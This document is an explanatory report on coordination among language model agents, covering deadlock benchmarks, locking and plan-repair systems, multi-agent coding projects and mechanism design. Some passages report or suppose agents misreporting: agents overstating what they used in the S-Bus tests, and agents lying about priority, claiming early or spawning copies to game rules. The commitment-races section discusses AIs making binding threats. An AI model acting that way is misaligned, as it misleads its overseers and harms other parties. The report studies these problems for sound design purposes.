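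The closest thing to a replication with newer models comes from the same researchers. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), they had the players take turns in a shuffled order and gave each player five turns. A meal took three turns, so a group could eat at most five meals. Each model played 30 episodes with five philosophers:

| Model | Deadlock | Meals per episode |
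|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 |

Even when players take turns, a capable model can deadlock in half its games. But the players could not exchange messages and never moved simultaneously, so we can't tell from this study whether newer models would do better in the original test or how much communication they would need. The study also had no random player for comparison.

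Mistral's result shows that the measure can mislead. Its players rarely deadlocked, but nobody ate. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's combined score gave a full point for avoiding deadlock, whether or not anyone ate, so Mistral scored 0.83, just below Claude's 0.87.

### Why copies of a model collide

Identical choices also cause trouble in practice. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at once and asked them to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in git) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They had no other means to coordinate, and many wrote small programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This resembles livelock because nearly all the activity was wasted,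 but it is not a deadlock because some jobs got through.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model. It suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol. But in another experiment, agents that could talk to each other still chose similar projects, and more than half built one of two kinds of program.

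Giving agents different titles does not help by itself. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a model to collect eight coloured balls within ten steps, without communicating. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. With the temperature at zero, the pair never finished, even when one agent was titled "Leader" and the other "Follower". After each collision, both changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

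More randomness helps only up to a point. If two agents choose among *K* balls with the same probabilities, the chance that they pick different ones is at most 1 − 1/*K*. That is seven in eight when eight balls are left, but only one in two when two are left. For *N* agents, the limit is:

(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

Five agents choosing among eight balls would therefore all pick different ones at most 21% of the time.

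Yuan and colleagues got better results by telling each agent to work out a division of the whole task and then take the part that fitted its title. Across all their tests of this kind, including those with targets that both agents had to choose together, the success rate was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when the agents tried to predict each other's moves. The agents' similarity was an advantage here because agents that think alike tend to arrive at the same division, in effect inventing the same rule.

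Agents can also create the missing difference by communicating. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a solution in which the agents exchange random numbers once and use a fixed ordering of the numbers to determine who does what. Exchanging numbers wouldn't resolve the conflict without that ordering, and if two agents draw the same number, they have to draw again.

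### Corrections without end

Agents can also get stuck even when they act at different times and are willing to adapt. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for coordinating agents that share files and other data. It describes two agents, one that must set *x* to half of *y* and another that must set *y* to half of *x*. Either agent could go first. If both numbers start at 16 and the agent setting *x* goes first, *x* becomes 8 and *y* becomes 4.

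Now suppose they work at the same time, and the system notifies each agent whenever the other changes a number it has used. Both read 16 and write 8. Each then learns that its starting figure was out of date and corrects its result, which makes the other's result out of date. Lyu and colleagues' remedy is to rank the agents before they start and notify only the lower-ranked one:

| | Both agents get notifications | Only the second agent gets them |
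|---|---|---|
| Start | *x* = 16, *y* = 16 | *x* = 16, *y* = 16 |
| Both write | *x* = 8, *y* = 8 | *x* = 8, *y* = 8 |
| First correction | *x* = 4, *y* = 4 | *x* = 8, *y* = 4 |
| Second correction | *x* = 2, *y* = 2 | Finished |
| Third correction | *x* = 1, *y* = 1 | |

In the left-hand column, the corrections never end. If the agents rounded down to whole numbers, they would stop at zero, which is also wrong. Neither agent makes a mistake, so a more capable model would not help if it only reacted to each notification. In the right-hand column, the first agent keeps its result and the second corrects its own once, which gives the same numbers as if the agents had worked one after the other.

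The two agents are reacting to each other, not negotiating. If they negotiated, one could notice the loop and offer to stop. That would work unless the other made the same offer and also stopped, which would leave both numbers wrong. Agreeing on who goes first would settle the order just as the fixed rank does, but the agents would have to agree while the numbers were already changing.

### A proof or a good record

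In DPBench, groups using three rounds of talk and groups using the left-right rule had no deadlocks in 20 episodes each. With so few episodes, the true rate for either could still be as high as 16%. The rule makes deadlock impossible if the players follow it, so the only uncertainty is whether they do. Talk has no such guarantee, and one of the 20 groups that talked for five rounds deadlocked.

Whether agents follow a rule depends on how the system enforces it. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared talk with several levels of enforcement on 48 tasks, such as building parts of a program that depend on each other. Most tasks involved between three and seven agents. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a protocol that specified when agents should take locks and send messages. A model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events within set limits, then searched the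 protocol for deadlocks and other faults. Eighteen of the 48 protocols failed at first, and Claude repaired them all in at most four attempts.

Agents running on the small model GPT-5 mini then carried out the tasks, with 432 runs for each arrangement. In two thirds of the runs, the researchers deliberately made one or two things go wrong.

| Arrangement | Deadlock or livelock | Runs that met every objective |
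|---|---|---|
| Agents share a chat room and have no protocol | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Agents have the protocol in their prompts | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Software also rejects messages and locks that the protocol does not provide for | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| A mediating program handles all locks and messages | 4.5% | 44.7% |

The agents with only a chat room had neither locks nor a rule, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to negotiation. Comparing the other three arrangements is more informative. When the prompt contained a correct protocol, a fifth of the runs still got stuck because the agents did not always follow it. Having the software reject invalid operations more than halved that rate. The remaining deadlocks arose when agents took permitted steps in the wrong order, which the software did not check.

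Agents also got stuck less often when the protocol was correct. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, 31.1% of runs got stuck under protocols that had failed the model checker, compared with 14.1% under the repaired versions. The same software rejected invalid operations in both cases.

The mediating program left the fewest runs stuck, but more than half of its runs did not meet every objective. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the agents could not depart from the protocol to finish the work another way. The model checker tested only for deadlock, so a protocol that passed could still have livelock or starvation. A rule guarantees only what its proof covers, and only while something enforces it. Repeated communication has so far made deadlock unlikely in one small test with one model, with no guaranteed limit on how often it can still occur.

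## Do locks still work when a task takes minutes or hours?

Locks and restarts suit databases because transactions there are short and easy to undo. A language model agent may take minutes between reading a file and changing it. It also tends to read far more than it needs, and it may act on systems that nobody can copy or roll back. Locks can still give correct results, but waiting for them may use up all the time that the agents save by working in parallel.

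### Two successful agents and a faulty service

Lyu and colleagues, who built CoAgent, recorded what can happen when two agents share a live system without any rule. The system was a cluster running several online services. Each service runs from an image, a packaged version of its program. A faulty update had put the wrong image on some of the services, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" of one service, called geo. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of real traffic, and B was to give it whatever image geo was using. The run went as follows:

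1. Agent A lists the services and finds three with the wrong image, including geo.
2. Agent B reads geo's image, which is still the wrong one.
3. Agent B creates the canary with that image.
4. Agent A repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the wrong image, and nothing would have drawn attention to it until the next release sent users there. Running the agents one after the other would have given the right result in either order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found four services to repair.

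A precedence graph would have arrows in both directions between A and B, because B read geo's image before A changed it, and A listed the services before B added one. Yet the agents never wrote to the same thing, since A changed only existing services and B only created a new one. Giving each agent its own part of the system to change, as Anthropic's manual advises for files, would therefore not have prevented the error.

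Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same, because every step was correct when the agent took it. This is only partly convincing. Agent A listed the services again at the end and saw the canary, but decided it was outside the task. A more careful agent might have checked the canary's image.

### What locking and restarting cost

The two tasks took 50.2 seconds when run one after the other and 53.1 seconds under two-phase locking, so the agents gained nothing by working at the same time. Both agents began by reading widely and kept read locks on what they had read. B could not create the canary because A had locked the list of services, and A could not repair geo because B had locked geo's image. The system broke this deadlock after about 16 seconds by aborting B, which then had to wait for A to finish before redoing all of its own work.

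Optimistic concurrency control took even longer, at 63.7 seconds. B had started by surveying the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs changed something that B had read. When B tried to finish, it failed the check. B could not tell from the failure which part of its work was out of date, so it threw away about 32 seconds of work and started again.

Both methods work less well when agents read widely. An agent may search an entire code repository to change one function. Locking then prevents other agents from changing anything it has read, possibly for hours, while optimistic control fails the agent's check if any of that material has changed. Restarts are also wasteful because the agent has to repeat all its reasoning.

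Optimistic control needs private copies, but changes to a running cluster take effect immediately. Locking avoids this problem, but when the system aborts an agent to break a deadlock, it has to undo that agent's changes. A cluster has no general way to do this, so Lyu and colleagues had to supply scripts for undoing each kind of change before they could test locking.

### Repairing a plan instead of starting again

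A language model can often judge whether a conflict matters, but a database cannot, so it can only delay or restart a transaction. For example, if another agent adds a line to a log file, an agent that has read the file can usually carry on. If geo's image changes, B has to correct the canary's image but can keep everything else.

CoAgent relies on this ability. It ranks the agents before they start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one after the other in that order. It has three main rules:

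1. An agent that reads something sees the changes of agents ranked above it, but not the changes of agents ranked below it.
2. If an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, the lower-ranked agent receives a notification. It decides whether its plan depended on the old version and, if so, repairs only the affected steps.
3. Changes take effect immediately. If two agents change the same thing in the wrong order, the software puts the changes into the right order, undoing and repeating them where necessary.

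Notifications travel only down the ranking, which prevents the endless corrections of the halving example.

The third rule requires a way to undo almost every action, so each tool saves what it would need to reverse an action before taking it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies the contents. Payments and emails can't be undone, so CoAgent still makes an agent delay actions like these until every higher-ranked agent has finished. A low-ranked agent may have to wait hours to send one email.

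With A ranked above B, the repair and the canary took 32.8 seconds. A changed geo's image after 15.7 seconds, and B received a notification without having to stop. B checked geo again and corrected the canary with a single command, 6.4 seconds after A's change. The whole run took one second longer than the run with no coordination, which had left the canary faulty.

Lyu and colleagues outline a proof that CoAgent's results are serialisable, but it relies on three assumptions about the agents. Each agent must be able to succeed when the agents run one at a time, in any order. Each must act only through tools that declare what they read and change, and must deal with a notification before doing anything else. An agent that receives a notification must also judge correctly what the notification affects. Proofs for databases don't need this last assumption, because the database decides what happens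 to a transaction that fails the check.

The second assumption is also hard to meet, since agents often work by typing commands, and software can't reliably tell what an arbitrary command will read or change. CoAgent doesn't let its agents type commands, so a separate agent builds tools for them on request. This agent may look at the system but not change it. In a test with 71 cluster problems, it built 25 tools. Twelve of them changed something, and all twelve could undo their changes. Agents with these tools solved 63 problems, compared with 45 for an agent that typed its own commands. This difference has little to do with conflicts between agents. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to the growing list of tools, which gave agents hints about faults that had come up before.

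### Ten pairs of tasks

The main experiment covered ten pairs of tasks, including the repair and the canary, with ten trials of each pair under each method. All agents ran on DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model.

| Method | Time for the repair and canary | Speed, ten pairs | Tokens, ten pairs | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 s | 1× | 1× | No parallel work |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong result | About 1.5× | About 1× | Correct in only 13% of trials |
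| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | 1.4× | 1.15× | Misjudged notifications in 5 of 100 trials |

Locking and optimistic control still worked in the sense that they made the results far more reliable than no coordination did. But a team using them would have done about as well by running its agents one at a time. CoAgent kept most of the speed of uncoordinated work.

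The experiment was a severe test of the classical methods. Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster repairs from existing benchmarks, in which tasks never compete, and wrote a second task for each that was certain to conflict with it. Kung and Robinson proposed optimistic control for systems in which conflicts are rare, and the experiment did not test it under those conditions. It is also unclear how much work each restart wasted, because Lyu and colleagues write in one place that the system aborted an agent at the first conflict, and in another that the agent ran to the end before failing the check.

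The tasks were also short. Two of them took 50 seconds when run one after the other, and the experiment did not cover tasks of several hours or teams of more than two agents. Locks would presumably do more damage over hours, but CoAgent's misjudgements would also become a bigger problem. Five misjudged trials in a hundred may be tolerable for a short task that brings one or two notifications. If a long task brought twenty, each with a 5% risk of misjudgement, an agent would get at least one wrong 64% of the time. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such mistakes, but did not test any in this experiment.

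### Reads that the system cannot see

CoAgent can notify an agent about a change only if it has a record of what the agent has read. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, tried to obtain this record without asking the agents to declare anything. S-Bus stores a group of agents' shared data and logs every item that each agent fetches. When an agent tries to save its work, S-Bus rejects the save if any of the items the agent fetched have since changed.

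In Khan's example, one agent writes instructions for updating a database and another writes tests for it. Both have read a shared description of the database, which is built for PostgreSQL. A third agent then switches the description to SQLite. The check forces the first two agents to read the new description and revise their work. Without it, they would save work for the wrong database, and nobody would see an error.

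But in the main test, each step's log contained only 26.1% of the items the agents referred to in that step. This is because an agent does not need to fetch a text again while it is still in the model's context (the text the model can draw on when it answers). A log kept for the whole session contained 99.8% of the items the agents said they had used. However, the agents overstated what they had used, as a language model that checked their claims rejected 32% of them and a human reviewer rejected 49%. Khan therefore puts coverage of the items that actually influenced the work below 70%.

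A longer log also has a drawback, because an agent may fail the check over something it read hours ago and never used. Khan's results suggest this could happen often. In 600 runs where each agent wrote its own part, the finished work was coherent every time, even when agents had used out-of-date information. This fits Lyu and colleagues' view that many conflicts don't matter.

S-Bus prevented agents from silently overwriting each other. In tests with heavy competition, S-Bus and two ordinary databases together refused 427,308 saves, and no overwrite got through on any of the three. But protecting every contribution can also do harm, because it preserves contributions that contradict each other. When several agents wrote a single text together, the result contradicted itself in 100% of runs with the protection and in 85.6% without it. A language model judged coherence and contradiction, and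 the agents ran mainly on GPT-4o mini, which is small and now old.

### How many failures are conflicts?

Lyu and colleagues built their pairs of tasks to conflict, so their results can't show how often agents fail for this reason. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for ICML, that such failures are common and that researchers mistake many conflicts over shared data for poor communication. In one of their examples, an agent reads the file utils.py and starts writing code that uses a function called f_A. While it is thinking, a second agent renames the function func_A. The program then breaks, even though both agents did their own jobs properly.

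Messages can cause the same problem. One agent announces a plan and a second sends a correction, but a third has already started on the original plan by the time the correction arrives. Better wording would not have helped, because the correction would still have arrived too late.

Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share something they can change, such as files, a message board or a game world. Their argument is persuasive for these agents, but not all the figures they cite from other work support it.

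In *Silo-Bench*, a benchmark by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), each agent holds part of the data, and the agents have to work out an answer together. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, of which 153 succeeded. In 37.2% of all runs, an agent submitted its answer before it had enough information, and in 29.9%, the agents ended up with different answers. Both problems occurred in 67 runs, so 135 runs, or 45% of the total, had at least one of them. Yang and colleagues evidently added the two percentages to conclude that conflicts account for 67.1% of failures, but the percentages are shares of all runs, not of failures, and adding them counts the 67 runs twice.

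If all 135 runs failed, the two problems occurred in about nine out of ten failures, which is more than Yang and colleagues claim. The harder question is whether these were conflicts. The data did not change during a run, so no agent could work from an outdated version of it. A rule that made everyone wait until all the data had arrived might have prevented the early submissions. But Liu and colleagues blame mainly poor reasoning, and in 28.6% of the runs an agent had received everything it needed and still calculated wrongly. (Three people are authors of both papers.)

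Yang and colleagues also write that the coordination cost in Silo-Bench reaches 100% "at high contention". That figure comes from teams of 50 and 100 agents, which solved none of the hardest tasks. A single agent with all the data solved only 27% and 10% of these tasks, respectively. The agents in the teams had a lot to tell each other, but they were not competing for a resource.

Another borrowed figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which classifies 36.9% of failures as "inter-agent misalignment" in its taxonomy, MAST. Yang and colleagues trace these failures to out-of-date reads and inconsistent data, but the category has no separate type for out-of-date reads or clashes over a resource. Lyu and colleagues cite the same category as evidence that conflicts are common.

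The best evidence in the paper comes from Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, and Yang and colleagues quote it correctly. A manager agent divided a programming job among two or four others. In one arrangement, all of them worked in the same folder, with instructions to stay out of each other's files. In the other, each had its own copy of the code. An agent that finished submitted its changes for merging, and if they clashed with changes already merged, it had to update its copy and resolve the clash itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores were:

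| Arrangement | Reproducing research papers | Writing software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Team in one folder, with instructions | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Team with separate copies | 63.3% | 59.1% |

Separate copies worked better than instructions on both kinds of job. They worked best where the job had no clear division into files and the manager had to invent one. But teams with separate copies took 15% longer than a single agent to reproduce the papers, and cost twice as much. They took more than twice as long to write the libraries, and cost four times as much. Geng and Neubig explain that the agents write code in parallel but merge it one at a time, after running tests.

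### Twenty agents and sixteen agents

Two reports from large coding projects seem to disagree about locks. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* gives a fuller account of Cursor's experiment, in which twenty agents did only as much work as one to three. Carlini had sixteen agents claim tasks with text files, and in two weeks they wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build the Linux kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000.

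The locks differed in what they covered and in who enforced them:

| | Cursor | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent locked | One file in which all agents recorded their plans and progress | One task, such as handling "if" statements |
| Who enforced the lock | Largely the agents | The version-control program git |
| What an agent did if it was too late | Wait | Pick another task |

At Cursor, every agent needed the same lock, so one agent that kept it too long held up the other nineteen. The agents also had to manage the lock themselves. They did it badly, and further instructions did not help. In the earlier report, Lin describes some agents trying to take a lock they already held and others changing the file without locking it.

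In Carlini's project, an agent might hold its claim for as long as the task took, but this delayed nobody while other tasks remained. An agent that forgot to remove its claim would have blocked only that task. The code itself had no locks. Each agent changed its own copy and then merged its work with everyone else's. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

The claims stopped helping when the agents ran out of separate tasks. Building the Linux kernel was one large task, and all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel's files, while the agents' compiler built only a random selection. Each agent then found different bugs in different files.

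The projects and models differed, so this comparison is not a controlled experiment. Carlini's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while Cursor had switched to OpenAI's models by the time it tried locks. But Cursor's later design suggests the same conclusion. Planning agents now hand out tasks, and each worker works on its own copy of the code without talking to other workers. With several hundred agents, this system saved up to about 1,000 changes an hour over a week.

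Cursor also gave up some control over quality to reach that speed. At first, a single agent checked and merged all the work, but hundreds of workers had to queue for it, so Cursor removed that agent. Requiring error-free code before every change also brought work to a standstill, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake. Lin reports that tolerating a small, steady number of errors worked better, and suggests a final round of repairs before release.

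Even larger teams can work together if the job suits them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents used a shared database to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The job took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Proofs of this kind are unusually easy to divide among agents. An agent that builds on another's result depends only on what the result states, not on how the other agent proved it, and a checking program rejects any step that does not follow. So one agent can rework a proof for hours without making anyone else's work out of date, as long as it doesn't change the statement being proved.

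## Which approach is easier to manipulate?

The agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked for the same principal, but agents with rival principals may gain by exaggerating, keeping secrets or making threats. Some fixed rules prevent this, but others are as easy to exploit as a negotiation.

### Lying to a rule

A procedure is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting what it wants, whatever the others report. A fixed ranking is strategy-proof. If Alice's agent always goes before Bob's, nothing either agent writes can change the order. A lottery is also strategy-proof if each principal has one ticket. But both rules ignore how much harm a delay would do, and a designer who wants to consider this usually has to ask the agents.

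In the protocol of Qian and colleagues, agents set their own priority. Suppose a team using it adds the rule that "critical" jobs go before "routine" ones and that the earlier request wins a tie. Bob's agent can then get ahead of the security repair by calling its tidying critical and asking a second earlier. Alice's agent has no higher label to respond with. Once every agent calls every job critical, the rule amounts to first come, first served.

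That rule rewards agents for claiming early. Bob's agent might claim auth.py at nine o'clock for work it will start at noon, and Alice's agent would wait three hours for a file nobody is using. Ranking by age, as in wait-die, has a similar weakness, because an agent could open a transaction long before it needs one. When slots are scarce, agents may also request them repeatedly, as agents did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

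A principal can also exploit a rule by running more copies of its agent. If Alice and Bob each have one agent in a lottery, each wins half the time. If Bob starts two more copies of his agent, he holds three of the four tickets and wins 75% of the time. Copying a program takes almost no effort, so the lottery has to give one ticket to each principal instead of each agent, which requires identifying the principal each agent works for.

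Someone still has to choose the fixed ranking, and Alice and Bob may both exaggerate the importance of their work at that stage. But they can do so only once, in front of people who know the project.

### A limit on honest procedures

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that it is impossible to close all such loopholes while still giving every agent a say. Their theorem has three conditions:

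- The procedure can produce at least three different outcomes.
- An agent may rank the outcomes in any order.
- The outcome depends only on the rankings that the agents report, with no element of chance.

Under these conditions, every strategy-proof procedure has a dictator, meaning one agent whose favourite outcome always wins.

For example, suppose five agents vote on three designs for a program, and ties go to the design that comes first in the alphabet:

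| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | X | Y | Z |
| Two | Y | X | Z |
| One | Z | Y | X |

If all the agents vote honestly, X and Y get two votes each and X wins the tie. The last agent prefers Y to X, so it can get a better result by voting for Y instead of Z, which makes Y win. A different voting rule might prevent this manipulation, but it will allow another one unless it has a dictator.

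Negotiation can be manipulated too. Gibbard's proof covers any procedure without an element of chance, including an exchange of proposals. If three or more outcomes are possible and no single agent can dictate the result, an agent's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do. It then has a reason to find out their plans and mislead them about its own.

But many conflicts between agents fall outside the theorem. If the team only has to decide whether Alice's or Bob's agent goes first, there are just two outcomes, and a majority vote would be strategy-proof. If each agent cares only about its own share, the agents can pick what they want in a fixed order, and none gains by picking something it wants less. Prioritised planning works this way, since each robot takes the best path that the higher-ranked robots have left. Charging the agents also avoids the theorem. Every agent prefers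 paying less to paying more, so the second condition no longer holds.

### Paying for priority

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the first turn on a machine is worth 80 to Alice's agent and 50 to Bob's. If both bid honestly, Alice's agent wins, pays 50 and gains 30. If it bid 60 instead, it would still pay 50, and if it bid below 50, it would lose the turn. Bob's agent could win only by bidding more than 80, and would then pay 80 for something worth 50. Bidding honestly is each agent's best strategy because its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it pays.

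*Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to paths. Each agent reports how much it values reaching its goal and how much each time step costs it. A program then chooses the set of paths with the highest total value after travel costs. Each agent pays for the harm it does to the others, measured as what they would have gained without it minus what they gain with it.

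Suppose two drones need the same narrow passage and one has to wait two steps. Each step of waiting costs drone A 6 and drone B 4. The program makes B wait, because that costs 8 instead of 12, and A pays 8 for B's wait. If B's owner claimed a cost of 7 per step, B would go first and save 8, but it would have to pay 12 for A's wait.

This method requires agents to have money or credits and to know what a delay costs in that currency. A coding agent may not know what an hour is worth to its principal. If the currency is real money, a rich principal can pay to go first. Someone all the principals trust has to collect the payments. Friedrich and colleagues also assume that agents don't lie about where they start and where they want to go.

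The program must also choose the best set of paths, which is very slow for large groups. A faster, approximate search usually breaks the guarantee, because an agent may be able to steer the search with a false report. Friedrich and colleagues avoid this by drawing 100 random rankings before looking at the reports. The program plans paths under each ranking and picks the plan with the highest reported value. False reports cannot add a plan to the list, so agents still do best by reporting honestly, although a better plan may exist outside the 100.

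Friedrich and colleagues tested their methods on maps with up to 3,000 agents. The version with 100 rankings produced more total value than a single random ranking, and in a test with 1,810 agents most payments were zero or very small. They call the single random ranking "first come, first served" and describe it as strategy-proof. A random ranking is strategy-proof, but agents can manipulate a real queue by racing to arrive first. According to Friedrich and colleagues, the European Union's rules for drone traffic use first come, first served.

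Payments also do not stop an agent from pretending to be several agents. Suppose Alice needs two machines for a job worth 100 to her, and one machine alone is useless. Each machine is worth only 10 to Bob. If both are honest, Alice gets the machines and pays 20. But suppose Bob registers two agents, and each claims that one of the machines is worth 100 to it. The program now gives both machines to Bob's agents, for an apparent total value of 200, and charges them nothing. The first agent pays nothing because its presence does not appear to reduce what the others gain. They could gain at most 100 without it, and they still appear to gain 100 with it, through Bob's second agent. The second agent pays nothing for the same reason.

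### Hiding what a deal is worth

In a negotiation, agents have a reason to hide how much they want a deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this can prevent good deals under any procedure. In their theorem, a seller and a buyer each know privately what an item is worth to them, and each knows only the range and likelihood of the other's values. The two ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. If both sides act in their own interest, no procedure can guarantee all of the following:

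- They trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

Suppose Bob's agent has a turn on a machine and Alice's agent wants to buy it. The turn is worth between $0 and $100 to each of them, with every amount equally likely. The agents name their prices at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

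Honest agents would always trade when they should, but each agent can improve its price by shading the truth. In the best-known equilibrium, which means that neither agent could do better by changing its own approach, they use these formulas:

buyer's offer = ⅔ × value to buyer + 8⅓

seller's asking price = ⅔ × value to seller + 25

To check the buyer's formula, note that the seller's asking prices are spread evenly upwards from $25. If the buyer offers *p*, the chance of a deal is proportional to *p* − 25. The average asking price among sellers who would accept is (25 + *p*) ÷ 2, so the buyer pays (3*p* + 25) ÷ 4 on average. If the turn is worth *v* to the buyer, its expected gain is proportional to:

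(*p* − 25) × (*v* − (3*p* + 25) ÷ 4)

This is highest when *p* = ⅔*v* + 8⅓. A similar calculation gives the seller's formula.

| Value to buyer | Value to seller | Offer | Asking price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | $48.33 | $51.67 | No deal, although both could have gained |
| $70 | $40 | $55.00 | $51.67 | Deal at $53.33 |

Under these formulas, the agents trade only if the turn is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller, which is a quarter of the range. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones. The agents gain an average of 9/64 of the range out of a possible 1/6, or 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case.

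A fixed price of $50 that each agent can only accept or refuse comes close, and neither agent can gain by lying. They trade when the turn is worth at least $50 to the buyer and at most $50 to the seller, which gives them 75% of the possible gains. Payments like those in the previous section could achieve 100%, but in the first row of the table, the buyer would pay $40 and the seller would receive $60, so someone else would have to add $20.

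### Binding oneself first

Agents can also use threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. Alice's and Bob's agents are in a similar position if both insist on going first and neither can work until they agree. In this table, the first number is the value to Alice's agent and the second is the value to Bob's:

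| | Bob's agent gives way | Bob's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent gives way | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| Alice's agent insists | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Alice's agent is certain that Bob's will insist, it does best to give way and get 2 instead of 0. Bob's agent therefore benefits from being unable to back down, as long as Alice's agent knows this in time. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about human bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Bob could commit his agent by removing its permission to accept second place. But if Alice does the same to her agent before she learns of Bob's move, both agents get 0.

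Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that the incentive to commit first could become dangerous among advanced AI systems. Agents that care only about the consequences of their choices will give in to a credible threat, so each wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. They may therefore commit before they have thought things through. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have different ideas of a fair share. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

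One objection is that intelligent agents would anticipate this, but Kokotajlo replies that waiting to think is what puts an agent at a disadvantage. To the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, Kokotajlo answers that a program can bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and that concern for reputation may restrain it less. Kokotajlo relies on argument rather than observation, and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

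The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, gives a simpler example in its 2026 agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late. Each could promise to back down if the demands turn out to be incompatible, but that promise would invite the other to demand more.

The center is therefore studying ways to make failed negotiations less harmful without changing what either side demands. For example, two AIs might agree that if their talks break down, they will still compete for control but will not use their most destructive weapons. Both would be better off, whatever they had planned to demand. But an AI may demand more if a breakdown would harm it less.

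A fixed rule could prevent the crash by recording commitments one at a time and rejecting any that conflict with an earlier one, as a lock does. But this would still reward the fastest agent, so agents would keep racing to commit first.

Language models already make incompatible demands in simple markets. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three buyers and three sellers each named one final price. The rule paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was high enough. When the agents knew only how the others ranked, groups running on Claude Opus 5.5 obtained 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew everyone's exact values, this fell to 64.1%. For Grok 4.7, it fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Sellers asked for more and buyers mostly offered less, so good trades fell through. In Myerson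 and Satterthwaite's theorem, secrecy prevents deals, but these agents lost deals because they knew how much they could gain from the other side.

### First offers and last offers

The order of offers can matter more than the arguments. Erdogan and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller take turns naming prices, with a limit of two, four or six messages. The last message could only accept or reject, so a limit of two meant one offer and one reply. Both agents ran on the same model. The table gives the seller's average share of the gains when they reached a deal:

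| Model | Messages | What the agents knew | Seller opened | Buyer opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | Only whether a deal was possible | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | Both exact values | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | Both exact values | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | Both exact values | 98.7% | 17.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 agents divided the gains almost equally in six-message negotiations. With the other models, the opening agent's advantage may come from making the last offer rather than the first, since it made both. The last offer works like a commitment because the other side must accept it or get nothing. When GPT-5.1 agents knew the exact values, 57% of six-message negotiations reached this final offer, compared with 17% when they knew only whether a deal was possible. In about three quarters of these final offers, the agent demanded a larger share than it had before.

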